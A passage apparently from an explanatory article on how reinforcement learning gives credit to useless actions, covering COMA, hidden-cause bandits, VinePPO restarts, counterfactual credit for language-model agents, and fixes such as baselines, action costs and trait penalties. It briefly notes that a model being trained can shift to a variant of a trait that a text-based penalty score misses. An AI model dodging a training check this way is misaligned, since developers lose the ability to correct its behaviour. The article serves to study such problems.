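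When the rewards in the skill-and-luck test were noisy, this method succeeded more often than the others. One replay per attempt doubled the number of simulated steps, but the method needed at most a quarter as many attempts. In a task that required a long sequence of correct actions, it used 16 replays per attempt and did not save steps overall. *Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking* (2026) avoids learning a counterfactual model by counting how often events occur together, which is exact but less general.

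### Teams and hidden causes

In 2018, Jakob Foerster and colleagues published COMA (counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients), a method for teams that share a reward. A central network estimates the team's expected reward, *Q*, for any combination of actions. A player's advantage is

*Q*(everyone's actual actions) − average *Q* over that player's possible actions,

with the teammates' actions unchanged and each alternative weighted by its probability under the player's policy. If a teammate is about to score, the estimate is the same whether a player at the far end of the rink skates in circles or stands still, so circling earns no credit. The central network can learn this only if the player sometimes does something else.

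*Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) applies a similar idea to teams of language models. It credits each model with the team's reward minus the reward the team would get without that model. In a pair where one model thinks about the problem and the other solves it, the thinker gets no credit if the solver would have succeeded alone. Checking this requires running the solver again by itself.

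In 2015, Elias Bareinboim, Andrew Forney and Judea Pearl studied hidden common causes in bandits, which are tasks where an agent repeatedly chooses among actions with immediate rewards. In the tasks they considered, something the agent cannot observe affects both the rewards and the agent's own inclinations. They treated the inclination as evidence about the hidden cause and compared actions only among cases with the same inclination.

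For example, suppose a person who can hear the humming machine operates its button, while a program that can't hear it tries to learn whether pressing helps. On each trial the person says whether they want to press, and then a coin toss determines whether they do.

| Person wants to | Reward if made to press | Reward if made to abstain |
|---|---|---|
| Press | 74% | 74% |
| Abstain | 26% | 26% |

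If the person always did what they wanted, the program would record only the 74% in the top row and the 26% in the bottom row, and would calculate a contingency of 0.48. Within each row, the contingency is zero. The person's wish predicts the reward because the wish depends on the hum, but pressing does not affect the reward.

Knowing what a person is inclined to choose can also help a program make better choices. Wang, Shi and Qi (2026), in *Blessing from Human-AI Interaction*, give an example in which a person who senses a hidden factor earns 0.6 on average, and a program that does not sense it earns 0.4. A program that also knows what the person would choose can earn 1.0, even if the person always misreads the hidden factor, because it can infer the factor equally well from choices that are consistently wrong. To learn this from recordings in which actions were not chosen at random, the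 program needs further assumptions about the hidden factor.

These methods address different routes to superstition:

| Method | Chance coincidence | Shared cause | Policy confounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindsight credit and COCOA | Blocked if hindsight probabilities are exact, otherwise reduced | Not blocked within a single action | Not blocked |
| Hindsight baseline | Reduced if the luck can be observed afterwards | Not blocked within a single action | Not blocked |
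| COMA | Reduced for luck due to teammates | Not blocked within a single action | Not blocked |
| Comparing equal inclinations | Not blocked | Blocked if the inclination captures the hidden cause's influence on the choice | Not blocked |

The shared-cause column reflects a limit on assigning credit to whole actions. In the simulation by Soubki and colleagues, each answer is one action, and choosing a sound answer that carries the mark raises the chance of reward, so even perfect credit assignment would spread the mark. Policy confounding remains because these methods learn from the agent's own experience, which contains few unusual situations once the agent settles into a routine.

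### Restarting a language model partway

A language model writes its answer in steps, so training can credit each step separately. VinePPO, which Amirhossein Kazemnejad and colleagues introduced in 2024, does this by restarting the model from intermediate points in the answer. It estimates the value of each point as the success rate of several fresh continuations, and credits each step with the change in value.

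Suppose a model solves a problem 75% of the time. If it opens with a useless pleasantry, its chance of success is still 75%, so the pleasantry's credit is zero. If it then makes an algebra mistake that lowers the chance to 10%, the mistake's credit is −0.65. If the final answer is wrong, a method that gives every step the same credit would penalise the pleasantry as much as the mistake.

The estimates are noisy. With nine continuations from each point, the typical error in the pleasantry's credit is about 0.20, compared with 0.43 when it receives the answer's reward minus a baseline of 0.75. Reducing the error to 0.05 would take 150 continuations from each point. Even with nine, restarting from each step of a ten-step answer generates about as much extra text as 50 full answers. Nevertheless, Kazemnejad and colleagues found that VinePPO outperformed ordinary PPO on mathematics problems and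 reached the same accuracy in less time overall.

Restarts also help when a trait and success share a cause, and nobody has to identify the trait. Suppose a model adopts a confident tone after it finds the right method. The tone does not change the chance of success from that point, so on average it earns no credit. It can still become more common, because training makes the model find the right method more often and the tone follows. Restarts do little about policy confounding, because they begin from points the model already reaches.

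An agent that has sent an email or changed a live database often can't go back and try again. Some methods for such agents therefore use a language model to estimate what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. According to *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), *Contextual Counterfactual Credit Assignment* compares the actual reward with an estimate of the reward if a default action had replaced one turn. This avoids rerunning the task, but the result depends on the default action and on the model that makes the estimate.

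*From Reasoning to Agentic* also covers a method that reviews finished attempts, and warns that knowing the outcome does not distinguish luck from causal contribution. Language models may be poor at making this distinction. Those that Carro and colleagues tested tended to infer causal links from medical records in which the outcome was equally likely with or without the supposed cause. A model assigning credit might therefore reward a useless server restart because the task succeeded.

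*Policy-Conditioned Counterfactual Credit for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning of Long-Horizon Language Agents* argues that most existing step rewards are correlational, because they reward steps that look like research, reflection or checking without estimating whether those steps contributed to success. It proposes estimating each step's contribution through interventions such as deleting the step.

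### Cheaper measures

Developers can also make superstition less likely without estimating what each action caused.

| Measure | Main cost | Helps against | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger batches | More data per update | Chance coincidence | Does not affect shared causes |
| Accurate baseline | Very little | Chance coincidence and some policy confounding | Rescaling the advantages can undo the benefit |
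| Forced exploration | Lost reward when the usual action is better | Policy confounding and settled habits | Random actions can ruin a long task |
| Small cost on every action | Loss of slightly useful actions | Useless actions of any origin | Encourages superstitious inaction |
| Trait penalty | Measuring the trait in every answer | One known trait of any origin | Someone must identify the trait first |

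**Larger batches** reduce the drift of a useless preference by using more data. Under the simple policy gradient rule, quadrupling the batch size halves the drift if the step size and the number of updates stay the same. If the developer also quadruples the step size, to learn equally fast from the same amount of data, the benefit disappears.

**An accurate baseline** is the measure that takes the least effort. When reward arrives on 80% of trials, it cuts the drift by more than half. It also helped Suau's agents when they left their usual paths, although rescaling the advantages removed this benefit in Key2Door.

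**Forced exploration** makes an agent keep trying alternatives after its policy has settled, so their results can still be compared. It is harder to use with language models, because replacing 1% of the tokens in a 500-token answer at random would change about five tokens, and one of those changes could spoil a calculation. A developer could instead make half the answers start with a pleasantry and half start without one, but would first have to notice that the model was adding pleasantries.

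**A small cost on every action** gives the agent a reason to drop useless ones. If each press costs *c*, the average change in the button agent's preference becomes

α × *p*(1 − *p*) × (ΔP − *c*).

For a useless button, this is negative. With a step size of 0.1 and a penalty of 0.05 for pressing, the pressing rate falls from 90% to 10% in about 5,300 trials on average. The same penalty would also teach the agent to stop pressing a button that raised the chance of reward by 3 percentage points, and it would strengthen the habit of an agent that had superstitiously learned never to press.

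Soubki and colleagues suggest a **trait penalty**, which they have not tested:

new reward = task reward − λ × trait score.

The earlier example, in which the mark appears on 80% of sound answers and 20% of poor ones, shows how large the penalty may need to be. Suppose a sound answer earns 1 and a poor one earns 0, and each update changes an answer's probability in proportion to its advantage. The covariance between the mark and the task reward is 0.15, and the penalty subtracts 0.25λ, so λ must be at least 0.6 to keep the mark from becoming more common at the start. With a smaller penalty, the mark becomes more common at first and declines only after sound answers have become more common. If λ is greater than 1, a poor answer without the mark gets a higher reward than a sound answer with it.

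The penalty also needs a reliable way to score the trait. A score based on the network's internal activity can become inaccurate during training because, as Soubki and colleagues note, the network may come to represent the trait differently. If the score is based on the text, the model can switch to a variant that the score misses. The penalty may also suppress legitimate uses of the trait, such as mentioning goblins in a fantasy story.

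Above all, someone has to know which trait to penalise. OpenAI checked for "goblin" only because a researcher had happened to notice the word.
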